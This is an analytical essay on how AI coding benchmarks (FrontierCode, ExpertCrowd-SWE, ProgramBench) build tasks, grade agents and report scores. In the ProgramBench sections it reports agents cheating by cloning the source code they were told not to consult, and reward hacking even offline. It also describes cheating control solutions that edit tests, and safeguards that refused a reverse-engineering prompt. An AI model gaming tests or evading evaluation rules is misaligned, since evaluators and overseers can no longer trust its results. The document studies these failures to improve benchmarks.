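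This can come close to an unfair test, as the bill-splitting library shows. Suppose the hidden tests also check a tip calculator that isn't in the complaint. If the tip calculator loses cents through the same faulty division, the agent can find the problem by searching the project, and a maintainer would probably want it fixed. If the tests instead require the tip calculator to round up to the nearest ten cents, only the test's author could know that. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to examine the code to tell whether the test is fair.

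Thoroughness can also conflict with the limits on scope. If an agent fixes the tip calculator, the maintainer may see the fix as thorough or as outside the task. Experienced contributors learn a project's preferences from earlier reviews, but an agent has only the guidelines and the code.

Other benchmarks avoid this problem by specifying everything. Cognition's example is a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features to include and leave out, describes the hidden tests and requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. An agent is therefore unlikely to fail because of a requirement it wasn't told about. But it also doesn't have to work out what a user wants, which is the ability Cognition hopes to measure.

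Like Cognition's FrontierCode, *sudo L7* (2026) grades more than whether the code works. It tests whether agents can take on the responsibilities of very senior engineers, and more than half of its gating criteria concern something other than functional correctness. An agent with working code can fail for making one overstated claim or not flagging a risk. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

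Cognition could partly test whether a blocker is fair by giving the prompt and the repository to several experienced developers who had not seen the rubric, then counting how many met it. If nine out of ten joined the lines of the warning, Claude Opus 4.8 would have missed something that contributors normally understand. If only five did, the blocker would look more like one maintainer's preference. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks benchmark makers to publish the hidden requirements that their tests assume, which would at least let outsiders argue about them. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so outsiders can debate LOG_WARNING but very few of the other blockers.

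### The first results

Lu and colleagues reported scores for three nested sets: Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks; Main, the 100 hardest; and Extended, all 150. They ran each model five times at every available reasoning effort and reported results for the best effort level. Someone answering for the project in streamer45's Hacker News thread added that the models ran in their makers' own scaffolds, such as Codex for GPT and Claude Code for Opus.

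Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. The low Diamond score became the headline, but Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Because the sets are nested, these figures also give an approximate score for each third of the benchmark. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the comparison:

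| Model | 50 easiest tasks | 50 middle tasks | 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.8 could therefore satisfy the maintainers' blockers on most of the easier tasks. The fall to 13% may reflect harder programming, stricter expectations or both. If Cognition chose the hardest tasks by looking at where models failed, any tasks with unfair blockers would also have ended up in Diamond, just as broken tasks ended up in OpenAI's audit sample from SWE-bench Verified.

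### What the 81% measures

Near the top of their post, Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they say that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, and they define misclassification to include false rejections as well as false positives. It would be a coincidence if both claims were true. The figure probably refers to false positives alone, since Cognition's Scott Wu mentioned only "~80% fewer false positives" in his announcement.

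Cognition measured this itself by analysing records of agents' attempts. In the post, it doesn't say how many attempts it used, which models made them or who decided whether each solution was really correct. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because falls from 10% to 1.9% and from 30% to 5.7% are both reductions of 81%.

The result also depends on what counts as correct. If "correct" means that the program behaves as requested, the LOG_WARNING blocker causes false rejections. If it means that the maintainer would merge the change, those rejections are right, but many solutions that pass SWE-Bench Pro's tests count as false acceptances, because that benchmark was not designed to measure code quality. FrontierCode would then do better partly because the comparison uses its own standard.

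Fewer false acceptances don't necessarily make a benchmark better at separating models. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones shrinks the gap between two models to 70% of its true size. Cutting false acceptances by 81% lowers their rate to 3.8%, and if nothing else changes, the grader preserves 86% of the gap. But adding blockers, an easy way to reduce false acceptances, tends to increase false rejections. If those rise to 30%, the grader preserves only 66% of the gap, slightly less than the original 70%.

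Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. Supporting that conclusion would require evidence on how often the grader accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones, and on whether it treats different models' styles equally. Their quality control makes it plausible that FrontierCode accepts fewer wrong solutions than the original SWE-Bench Pro did. The 81% figure can't establish more than that, and it predates the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 by three months.

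### Version 1.1 restricts what agents may look up

Cognition revised FrontierCode within about a month. In its 30 June post, the company warned that coming adjustments might shift rankings slightly. By 9 July, Cognition's *GPT-5.6 models are now available in Devin* (2026) was reporting scores on version 1.1.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version distinguishes ordinary internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution, and a run flagged for unfair use scores zero. The June post had no such rule, which was clearly needed because keeping the tasks private doesn't hide the projects they come from. Cognition later disclosed that the reference solution differed from the project's merged change in 60% of the original tasks, so in the other 40%, an agent that found the merged change had found the reference solution. Version 1.1 also dropped the Diamond set and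 kept Main and Extended.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes the checks in version 2.0. A program scans the record of each attempt, and the attempt scores zero if the agent used the reference solution, opened the original pull request or downloaded the project's later code. If a passing attempt shows less certain signs of cheating, such as a download from a copy of the repository, a model reviews the evidence.

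SWE-Bench Pro V2 cuts off network access instead, which is simpler and harder to evade. Cognition's approach lets agents read documentation as developers do, but its reliability depends on recognising every way of finding the answer. The reviewing model, Claude Opus 5.5, is also the top scorer on version 2.0, so it sometimes reviews its own runs.

Scores on Main rose after the revision, from a best of 34.3% in June to 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Newer models must account for some of that rise, but the revision may have contributed too, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress on a fixed test.

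### Version 2.0 asks for more

Version 2.0 has 132 tasks and draws on 55% more repositories, which would be about 56 repositories if Cognition is comparing with the original 36. The new tasks include security patches and performance improvements. Tasks have 43% more blockers than before. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

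Every model that Cognition lists scored lower on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
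| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The difference between the best and worst scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Cognition presents this as clearer separation between tiers of ability, and the gap between the top two models and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The order of the top two is less certain, because Claude Opus 5.5 leads by only 2.7 points. With 132 tasks, a score near 45% has a standard error of up to four points, however many times each model runs.

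The wide spread in scores is hard to interpret, though, because the tasks became larger at the same time as the grading became stricter. The table doesn't show how much of each model's loss came from harder programming and how much from the added blockers. According to Artificial Analysis, passing solutions score between 70% and 100% in this version, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in 45.5% to 65% of its attempts.

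Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0 because the model it started from fell too. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which advertised the score of 50.0% in September, disclosed that the company had trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks. This counts against the suspicion that the company had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks.

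Cognition's reference solutions also differ more often from the projects' merged changes, in 80% of the tasks, up from 60%. Reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an auditing agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people had checked it. Correcting the reference makes sense in such cases. Another advantage is that an agent may fail if it simply reproduces the public fix.

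But those merged changes had already passed a maintainer's review. If many of them would fail the blockers, FrontierCode is stricter than its stated standard, which is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Some of the differences may be minor or arise because a task combines several pull requests. Cognition could check this by grading the merged changes as if an agent had submitted them, which would also provide a human baseline like METR's. Without one, it is hard to know whether 45.5% is far below what a competent contributor would score.

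Artificial Analysis now runs version 2.0 too, with three attempts per task and GPT-6 Luna as the judge of code quality. This gives outsiders a set of scores that Cognition didn't produce. But Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tests and rubrics, so a solution that fails an unfair blocker will usually fail it in both sets of results.

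## ExpertCrowd-SWE: practising engineers write tasks under repeated review

FrontierCode's maintainers often started from changes their projects had already merged, so part of the answer was public. Toptal, which runs a network of freelance engineers, wanted tasks whose solutions nobody had published. In November 2026 it released 100 of them as ExpertCrowd-SWE, which runs on HUD's platform. It announced the benchmark in *ExpertCrowd and HUD Collaborate to Advance AI Training and Evaluation* (2026). Pigott and six co-authors cite OpenAI's July call for benchmarks built by experienced developers as part of their reason for making it.

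The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Task authors write each prompt as a ticket, the kind of short request a senior engineer might give a colleague. The median ticket has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

### A draft before any code

An author first sends a reviewer a short draft with the ticket, the project and exact saved version the task will use, and a grading plan that lists the checks and marks the essential ones. Nobody builds anything until the reviewer approves the draft, and a draft that nearly meets the standard is still rejected. Reviewers turn down drafts that are hard to read, dictate an implementation, rely only on an AI judge or pose a problem the author has not solved.

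If the bill-splitting task went through this process, the reviewer could see from the grading plan that the author meant to accept only 334, 333 and 333. Changing the plan at that stage would take a few minutes. OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had no chance to make such a change.

After approval, the author builds the environment, the reference solution and the grader. Authors may use AI to help set up the environment but not to come up with the task or write the reference solution. Pigott doesn't explain how Toptal enforces this rule.

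The author then has Claude Opus 5 attempt the task five times. If all five attempts score zero, the author has to investigate, because a very hard task and a broken grader produce the same result. These trials stop after 100 steps, while the final evaluation allowed 1,000. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, took 128 steps or more in about three quarters of its final runs. If Claude Opus 5 takes a similar number of steps, many of its trial runs ended before it had finished, so a low trial score is weak evidence that the task is hard.

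Finally, a senior engineer examines the prompt, environment, reference solution, grader and records of model runs, and returns the task if anything falls short.

Thirty-nine engineers helped write tasks, but the final 100 come from only 17 of them. Pigott lists the reasons for 13 rejections: four untested reference solutions, three poor graders, three tasks or projects that were too small, two incomplete submissions and one impossible task. The paper doesn't say how many candidate tasks there were, so it is unclear how many Toptal dropped for poor quality and how many because they were too easy for models.

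### What may make a task hard

Toptal's instructions to authors require that difficulty come from reasoning and never from missing information. They name four acceptable sources of difficulty and four unacceptable ones, which the bill-splitting library can illustrate:

| Source of difficulty | Allowed? | In the bill-splitting library |
|---|---|---|
| Several parts of the code must change together | Yes | The calculation, the stored bill and the receipt must all agree |
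| A real trade-off | Yes | Splitting a million bills must get faster without losing a cent |
| An unwritten convention that the code reveals | Yes | Every amount in the project is a whole number of cents |
| An early decision that shapes later steps | Yes | The choice of who pays the spare cent determines how refunds work |
| A fact that appears nowhere in the project | No | The tests require tips to round up to the nearest ten cents |
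| A single acceptable implementation that the prompt doesn't signal | No | The tests accept only 334, 333 and 333 |
| One file that gives away the whole answer | No | An unused file contains the finished fix |
| A grader or reference solution that the agent can read | No | The hidden tests are in the project folder |

The last two faults make a task too easy, while the two above them make it unfair. Toptal also encourages authors to combine two kinds of work, such as speed and error handling, because a task with only one is usually too easy.

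The rule about unwritten conventions is similar to the test in the LOG_WARNING case, which was whether a careful developer could infer the expectation from the code. The rule is sensible, but people who know a project well are poor judges of what a newcomer could discover, and Toptal chose its task writers for that knowledge. The senior engineer gives a second opinion, but only after seeing the reference solution. The blind re-implementation in SWE-Bench Pro V2 was a stronger check, and Pigott reports no such attempts.

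### Calibrating the grader

Each time someone builds a task's environment, the real grader runs on three versions of the project. The reference solution must score 1 and pass every criterion. The untouched code and a version that adds only a comment must both score 0 and fail every criterion. If any of these results is wrong, the build fails.

This catches many simple mistakes. If the bill-splitting grader tried only a bill of 9.00 for three people, the broken code would pass and the build would stop. If a missing library kept a test from running, the reference solution would fail. The inert change exposes a grader that gives credit for any edit.

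Calibration also prevents authors from giving credit for things the old code already does. The broken library splits 10.00 into three equal shares of 3.33, so an author could not award points for keeping the shares within a cent of each other. An author also could not award points for keeping the project's older tests passing, since an agent could earn them by doing nothing. To protect existing behaviour, an author can use a gate, a condition that carries no weight but reduces the score to zero if it fails. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates. In the other 86, an agent that breaks an old feature loses credit only if a check on the new behaviour also depends on that feature.

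Calibration can't detect a grader that is too strict. A test that accepts only 334, 333 and 333 passes calibration because it gives the reference solution full credit and the untouched code none. Calibration also can't detect a grader that accepts a wrong fix, such as adding one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder.

Toptal therefore added control solutions to nearly half of the tasks, and the grader has to classify them correctly. Of these tasks, 35 have a valid alternative to the reference solution, which must pass. A cheating solution, such as one that edits the tests, recognises the grader's inputs or switches off the feature being tested, is included in 30 and must fail. A lazy solution is included in 42 and must score low.

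Alternative solutions matter most for detecting false rejections, but 65 tasks have none. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, including some of those 65, so the graders for these 47 tasks accept a solution other than the author's. For up to 53 tasks, though, the author's solution is the only one known to earn full credit.

### Partial credit, caps and gates

FrontierCode gives no credit to a solution that fails a blocker. ExpertCrowd-SWE's graders instead award partial credit and cap it when a blocker fails. The author divides a task into criteria, with a median of ten, and gives each a weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1. The grader gives each criterion a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

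$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails,} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if all gates pass but a blocker fails,} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is the cap that applies to that task, a number below 1.

Suppose a bill-splitting ticket asks for three things: ordinary bills must add up (weight 0.5), refunds must add up (0.3) and the receipt must show who paid the spare cent (0.2). An agent that does everything except the receipt scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the author made the receipt a blocker with a cap of 0.6, the same solution scores 0.6. If the agent also edited the project's existing tests and a gate forbids that, it scores 0. The cap doesn't change scores already below 0.6, so an agent that fixes only refunds still scores 0.3.

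Nearly all the criteria are programs that check behaviour through a project's public interface, so they shouldn't depend on what the agent names its internal functions. Ten tasks include a criterion that a language model grades, and these criteria make up 0.85% of the benchmark's weight. The score therefore depends much less on grading by a model than FrontierCode's does, but it also leaves readability largely unmeasured.

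Partial credit makes the score less sensitive to grading errors than FrontierCode's all-or-nothing blockers do. If each of ten equally weighted criteria wrongly fails a good solution 2% of the time, the solution loses two points out of 100 on average but misses full credit 18% of the time. The share of perfect runs therefore remains sensitive to small grading errors.

The disadvantage is that a score of 0.8 has no clear meaning for someone who needs working software. The missing fifth might be a receipt or the reason for the whole change, depending on how the author set the weights. In 42 tasks, Toptal's lazy solutions serve part of the purpose of FrontierCode's four trial solutions, but they show only that very poor work scores low, not that a maintainer would prefer a solution that scores 0.8 to one that scores 0.6.

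### The results

Toptal tested seven models between 1 and 10 October 2026, with five scored runs per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task, which leaves 3,495 runs instead of 3,500. Every model ran offline on HUD's platform with the type of tools its developer trains it to use, and not in a product such as Claude Code. The ± columns give 95% intervals in percentage points:

| Model | Score | Uncertainty from task choice | Uncertainty from reruns | Runs with full credit |
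|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% is the average share of credit it earned, and only about a quarter of its runs met every criterion. The difference between partial and complete success was even larger on another benchmark, SWE-CoWork, where the same two leaders passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but finished fewer than 8% of their assignments (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

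Pigott defends partial credit by pointing to the bottom four models, which would all score between 1% and 4% if only perfect runs counted. Partial credit puts Gemini clearly ahead of the other three, which remain tied.

The top two models have similar averages but different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Astra also took a median of 33 steps per run, about a fifth as many as Opus. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to work might prefer Astra.

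Failed blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of all runs, and failed gates set another 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and Astra 2.9, but the ranking would have stayed the same. The gates had almost no effect on Gemini's and Qwen's results, because the runs set to zero had scored almost nothing anyway.

One gated task concerns what should happen when somebody cancels a job in Asynq, a tool that runs background jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%, despite scoring less than half as much as Opus on the whole benchmark. Pigott presents this as the clearest case of a gate catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. That may be right, but a strong model would also fail every run if the gate rejected a reasonable reading of the ticket. The paper doesn't describe what Opus did, so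 readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

### Why the choice of tasks matters more than reruns

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Toptal's five runs per task reduce that noise, but not the uncertainty from choosing these 100 tasks instead of another equally reasonable 100.

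The choice of tasks could change which model ranks first. The scores of the top two models, Opus and Astra, differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Overall, Opus leads by 3.6 points. If Toptal had replaced five of the tasks that strongly favour Opus with five that favour Astra just as strongly, the gap would have moved by at least four points, enough to put Astra first.

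The two kinds of uncertainty combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_R^2/n}{N},$$

where SE is the standard error of the score, $\sigma_T$ is how much a model's true average varies from task to task, $\sigma_R$ is how much its runs vary within a task, $n$ is the number of runs per task and $N$ is the number of tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval of ±4.7 implies that the top of the fraction is about 575. Its runs vary by 13.6 points within a typical task, so with five runs the second term is $13.6^2/5$, or about 37. Running every task forever would therefore narrow the interval only from ±4.7 to about ±4.5. Using four times as many tasks would halve it.

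The intervals in the rerun column can be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 has the narrowest, ±0.4, although its runs vary more within a task than any other model's. With that much variation, 500 independent runs should give an interval of at least ±1.5. Toptal calculated the interval from five totals, one for each round of runs, and these were probably close together partly by chance.

Pigott compares two models by their difference on each task, which removes the effect of tasks that are easy or hard for both. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini have overlapping intervals in the table, but the paired comparison puts Fable 6.5 points ahead, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. For Opus and Astra, the interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7, which includes zero, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is better.

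Opus also scores slightly higher than Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 and Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench. This adds only a little evidence for Opus, since the same model would lead on all three benchmarks one time in four if each result were a coin toss.

Toptal reports confidence intervals, which is better than usual. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench among several influential agent benchmarks that published scores without them. But Toptal's intervals treat the 100 tasks as independent, even though 17 people wrote them and tasks by the same person may share a field, ticket style and grading habits. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for visual software, addresses a similar problem by also resampling whole families of related tasks.

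If each author wrote about six tasks and scores on tasks by the same author had a correlation of 0.2, the intervals would be about 40% wider. Opus's would grow from ±4.7 to ±6.6. A similar widening could make Fable's lead over Gemini statistically uncertain, but the gap between the top two models and the rest is large enough to remain clear.

### Selecting tasks that models fail

Toptal chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models. The difficulty leaves room for models to improve. No task was fully solved by all seven models, and on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five attempts. It also helps show differences between models. Pigott reports that four models score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, another benchmark of authored tasks, but they are 34.8 points apart here, though the two benchmarks also differ in grading and set-up.

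Selecting tasks with low model scores risks favouring broken ones, because models fail those too. This helps explain why flaws were so common in the sample that OpenAI audited from SWE-bench Verified. Suppose Toptal had started with 300 candidates, 15 of them with unfair graders, and kept the 100 with the lowest scores. All 15 would probably have stayed, raising the share of unfair tasks from 5% to 15%. Toptal's reviews should have removed many such tasks beforehand, but any that got through were more likely to be selected than sound tasks.

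The hardest task is a reasonable place to look for a ticket that omits necessary information. It asks for a way to export SystemVerilog, a language for describing hardware, from the CirC compiler. All seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. They may all have met the same small criterion and found the rest too difficult, or something the ticket doesn't mention may have blocked them all. The reference solution proves that somebody who knows the answer can satisfy the grader, but it doesn't prove that the ticket gives enough information to reach that answer.

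Task selection can also affect the ranking. Pigott doesn't name the models Toptal used to select tasks, but task authors had already tried every task on Claude Opus 5. If those results influenced selection, the benchmark contains more tasks that Claude models tend to fail, and Claude Opus 5.5's real lead could be larger than 3.6 points.

Tasks chosen to be hard for October's models may not stay hard for long. Sobel (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* that the newer Claude model solved 71% of 26 difficult coding tasks on the first attempt, compared with 53% for the version Toptal tested.

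### Reruns after an agent hits a limit

Toptal discarded and repeated any run in which the agent exceeded 1,000 steps or the limit on the length of the model's output. It discarded 55 of Gemini's runs, 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's, two of Grok's and none of Astra's.

Discarding runs could explain the whole difference between the leaders. If Opus's 27 discarded runs had counted as zeros alongside its 500 scored runs, its average would have been about $67.3 \times 500/527$, or 63.9%, compared with Astra's 63.7%. The same change would have lowered Gemini's score from 40.0% to about 36%, only 2.5 points ahead of Qwen.

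Scoring the discarded runs as zero is the harshest assumption, because an interrupted agent may have done useful work. If the discarded Opus runs had earned half its usual credit, its average would have been 65.6%. There is a case for discarding runs that hit the output limits, which were the platform's defaults and differed between models, because a developer using the same model might set a higher limit. But an agent that uses 1,000 steps without finishing has failed in a way that a paying user would notice. Pigott doesn't separate the two kinds of limit. Reporting the scores with and without the discarded runs would have shown how much the choice mattered.

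### New changes in public code

Agents can't find published fixes for these tasks the way some did on GitHub for SWE-Bench Pro. Task authors may not reuse a bug that somebody has already fixed in public, or use an employer's or client's code. The agent works offline, and Toptal removes its access to later versions of the project.

Most of the starting code is recent too, with a median date of 4 September 2026, about a month before the tests. Toptal compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and had a language model review the closest matches. None of the tasks duplicated an existing one, though a minority involve the same part of a project.

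The surrounding code is less new. Ninety-eight of the tasks ask for changes to unmodified public projects, and models have probably seen much of that code in training. The title of Pigott's paper refers to "unfamiliar codebases", but Pigott concedes that the code will look familiar to models. A model that knows SQLAlchemy, a popular database library, has an advantage when changing it that it would lack in a company's private code. An experienced developer would have the same advantage, so this is not cheating, but it limits how well the scores can predict performance on private projects.

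The comparison with other benchmarks also can't detect every earlier solution. Some tasks come from long-standing open issues, and the discussion may already contain an unmerged fix. Toptal does watch the projects for new changes that overlap with its reference solutions, and this monitoring will matter more as the tasks age.

### The grader audit is still a plan

Pigott plans to have an independent judge examine a sample of the agents' runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees with the graders. The audit could estimate how often the graders reject correct work and accept wrong work, and show whether those rates differ between models. Calibration can't provide these figures, because it uses solutions that the makers chose. The Asynq and CirC tasks would be good to include, as would tasks with no valid alternative among their control solutions.

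Outsiders can do some of this themselves with the 24 public tasks, which come with their graders and results, but they have to rely on Toptal for the 76 private ones. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should appear without its audit results, and by that standard Toptal published the ranking too early.

Toptal also has a commercial interest in the outcome. ExpertCrowd is its platform for training and improving AI models, and a benchmark of expert-written tasks that leading models fail advertises the experts. The paper lists five plans for future work, beginning with the grader audit and ending with an extension to other professions. Toptal carried out part of the last plan on 30 November by releasing a management consulting benchmark, announced in *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026).

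## ProgramBench and Senior SWE-Bench: agents take over part of the work

FrontierCode took its maintainers thousands of hours, and newer models may master it within months, after which the work would have to start again. Agents can compile a project, write tests for it and look for mistakes in other agents' work, so several teams have given them some of this work.

SWE-rebench V2 automates almost all of its task construction. Its pipeline mines pull requests, sets up an environment for each, extracts the tests and filters out tasks that look ambiguous or invalid. Nobody checks the tasks one by one. The pipeline has produced more than 32,000 tasks from over 3,600 repositories in 20 programming languages. Screening that many by hand would have taken about 144,000 hours at the SWE-bench Verified rate of four and a half hours per task. However, the fixes are public, and the tests still come from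 developers who had one solution in mind.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that expert-written tasks often contain unstated assumptions and brittle graders that human annotators can't reliably catch. The pyreverse task, which got past three reviewers in 2024, is an example.

### Rebuilding a program without its code

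*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), released in May 2026 by a team from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, is an ambitious attempt to have agents build a benchmark. It uses 200 open-source command-line programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent being tested gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has six hours to write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original but can't read its code, and it has no internet access.

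Suppose the bill-splitting library came as a program called `split`. The agent types `split 1000 3`, sees `334 333 333` and has to write code that prints the same output. A hidden test that accepts only those three numbers is fair, because the agent can run the command to find out who pays the spare cent. The tests check only the program's behaviour, so the agent can organise its code and name its functions as it likes.

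The drawback is that the agent has to copy the original's bugs. If the original `split` divides 1000 cents three ways and prints 333 three times, losing a cent, a version whose shares add up to 1000 fails.

### How an agent built the tasks

Yang and colleagues looked for projects in compiled languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the remaining work. It compiled each program, wrote the tests and removed anything from the documentation that revealed how the code worked. They capped the cost of each of these three jobs at $3 per program, so the model fees for 200 tasks were at most $1,800, not counting discarded candidates.

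To write the tests, the agent read the source code, ran the program with many inputs and recorded what happened. It then measured which lines of code its tests had run and wrote more tests to cover the rest. The finished benchmark has a median of 770 tests per task, whereas a single prompt asking for a thorough set yielded about 28.

Every test had to pass on the original program each time it ran and fail on a dummy program, which serves the same purpose as the inert change in ExpertCrowd-SWE. A test that checks only whether `split` exits without an error would pass on the dummy, so the team would discard it. Fixed rules also flagged weak tests while the agent was still writing them. With this feedback, the share of tests that the dummy could pass fell from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the team then deleted those that still passed. Four leading models had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower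 on the new tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

The agent's tests ran an average of 79.7% of each program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This comparison slightly favors the agent because many projects have few tests of the whole program. On twelve projects that do have them, the agent's tests ran 62% of the lines and the developers' tests ran 66%. A test can run a line without checking its result, but this is still good work for a few dollars.

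### What a score of zero means

Yang and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the new program passed every test. None of the nine models tested solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A week after the launch, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve one, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the models. If a program has an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it will pass all 770 only 46% of the time. A single unfair test makes the task practically impossible. Some models also stopped early. GPT-5.4, for example, typically submitted after 17 commands. Each model had only one run per task.

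ProgramBench also has no human baseline. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. They argue that every task is solvable because the agent can observe any behaviour that the tests check. But the agent that wrote the tests could use the source code to choose commands, while the agent solving the task has to come up with them without it.

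The team audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation, but they seem to have missed at least one case. The tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. An agent could discover them only by guessing their names or remembering the real program.

For MirrorCode, a similar benchmark from Epoch AI, people vetted the programs by hand and kept those that a human engineer could plausibly rebuild. Epoch AI reported that AI could already do some tasks that take weeks. Yang and colleagues decided against such vetting because they found the line between meaningful behaviour and accidental detail too subjective. Their concern is reasonable, since the eighth decimal place matters for a satellite but not for a restaurant bill. But leaving everything in is also a judgement, and it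 may have contributed to the zero result.

Later scores also need care because a result published under Claude Fable 5's name could come largely from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows Fable 5 with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. In a fallback, Anthropic's safeguards pass the request to Opus 4.8. ProgramBench's prompt describes the work as reverse engineering, which may have triggered the safeguards.

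### Nine judges and a disputed rule

Yang and colleagues first tried giving agents internet access and having models detect cheating afterwards. The prompt told agents not to look up the source code. Nine judges from three model families read each record and voted on whether the agent had cheated. They flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In most flagged tasks, the agent had looked up the source code, for instance by cloning the project or installing it as a package.

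But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries already stored on its machine. Five judges called this cheating, and four called it ordinary research. More judges wouldn't have settled the question, because the rule was unclear and somebody had to decide what it should be. The researchers gave up on settling it and cut off internet access.

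They also tested for memorization by making models use a different programming language from the original's. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, as one would expect if they had been recalling code. But all three GPT models did better by 4.2 percentage points, so the results are inconclusive.

### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a new set of 50 tasks with the same design as ProgramBench. Vetto says it audited the original benchmark and designed its own process around the failures it found. Its new controls are meant to address duplicate tests, faulty environments, unfairness and openings for gaming. Vetto is a vendor with a commercial reason to find fault with the original, so outside evidence for each complaint matters.

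Duplicate tests distort partial scores. Suppose `split` has ten features and 100 tests, of which 91 check ordinary bills and the other nine check one feature each. An agent that gets only ordinary bills right scores 91%, and one that gets everything else right scores 9%. Duplicates affect the share of tests an agent passes, and so whether it reaches the 95% threshold, but not whether it solves the whole task. Yang and colleagues concede that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

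The seqtk case supports the complaint about unfairness, and the complaint about gaming also has support. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, notes that ProgramBench's own team later reported reward hacking even with the internet blocked. The evidence on environments is weaker. Yang and colleagues found leftover build files that gave away parts of the code, but they fixed this before release by copying only the finished program into a clean environment.

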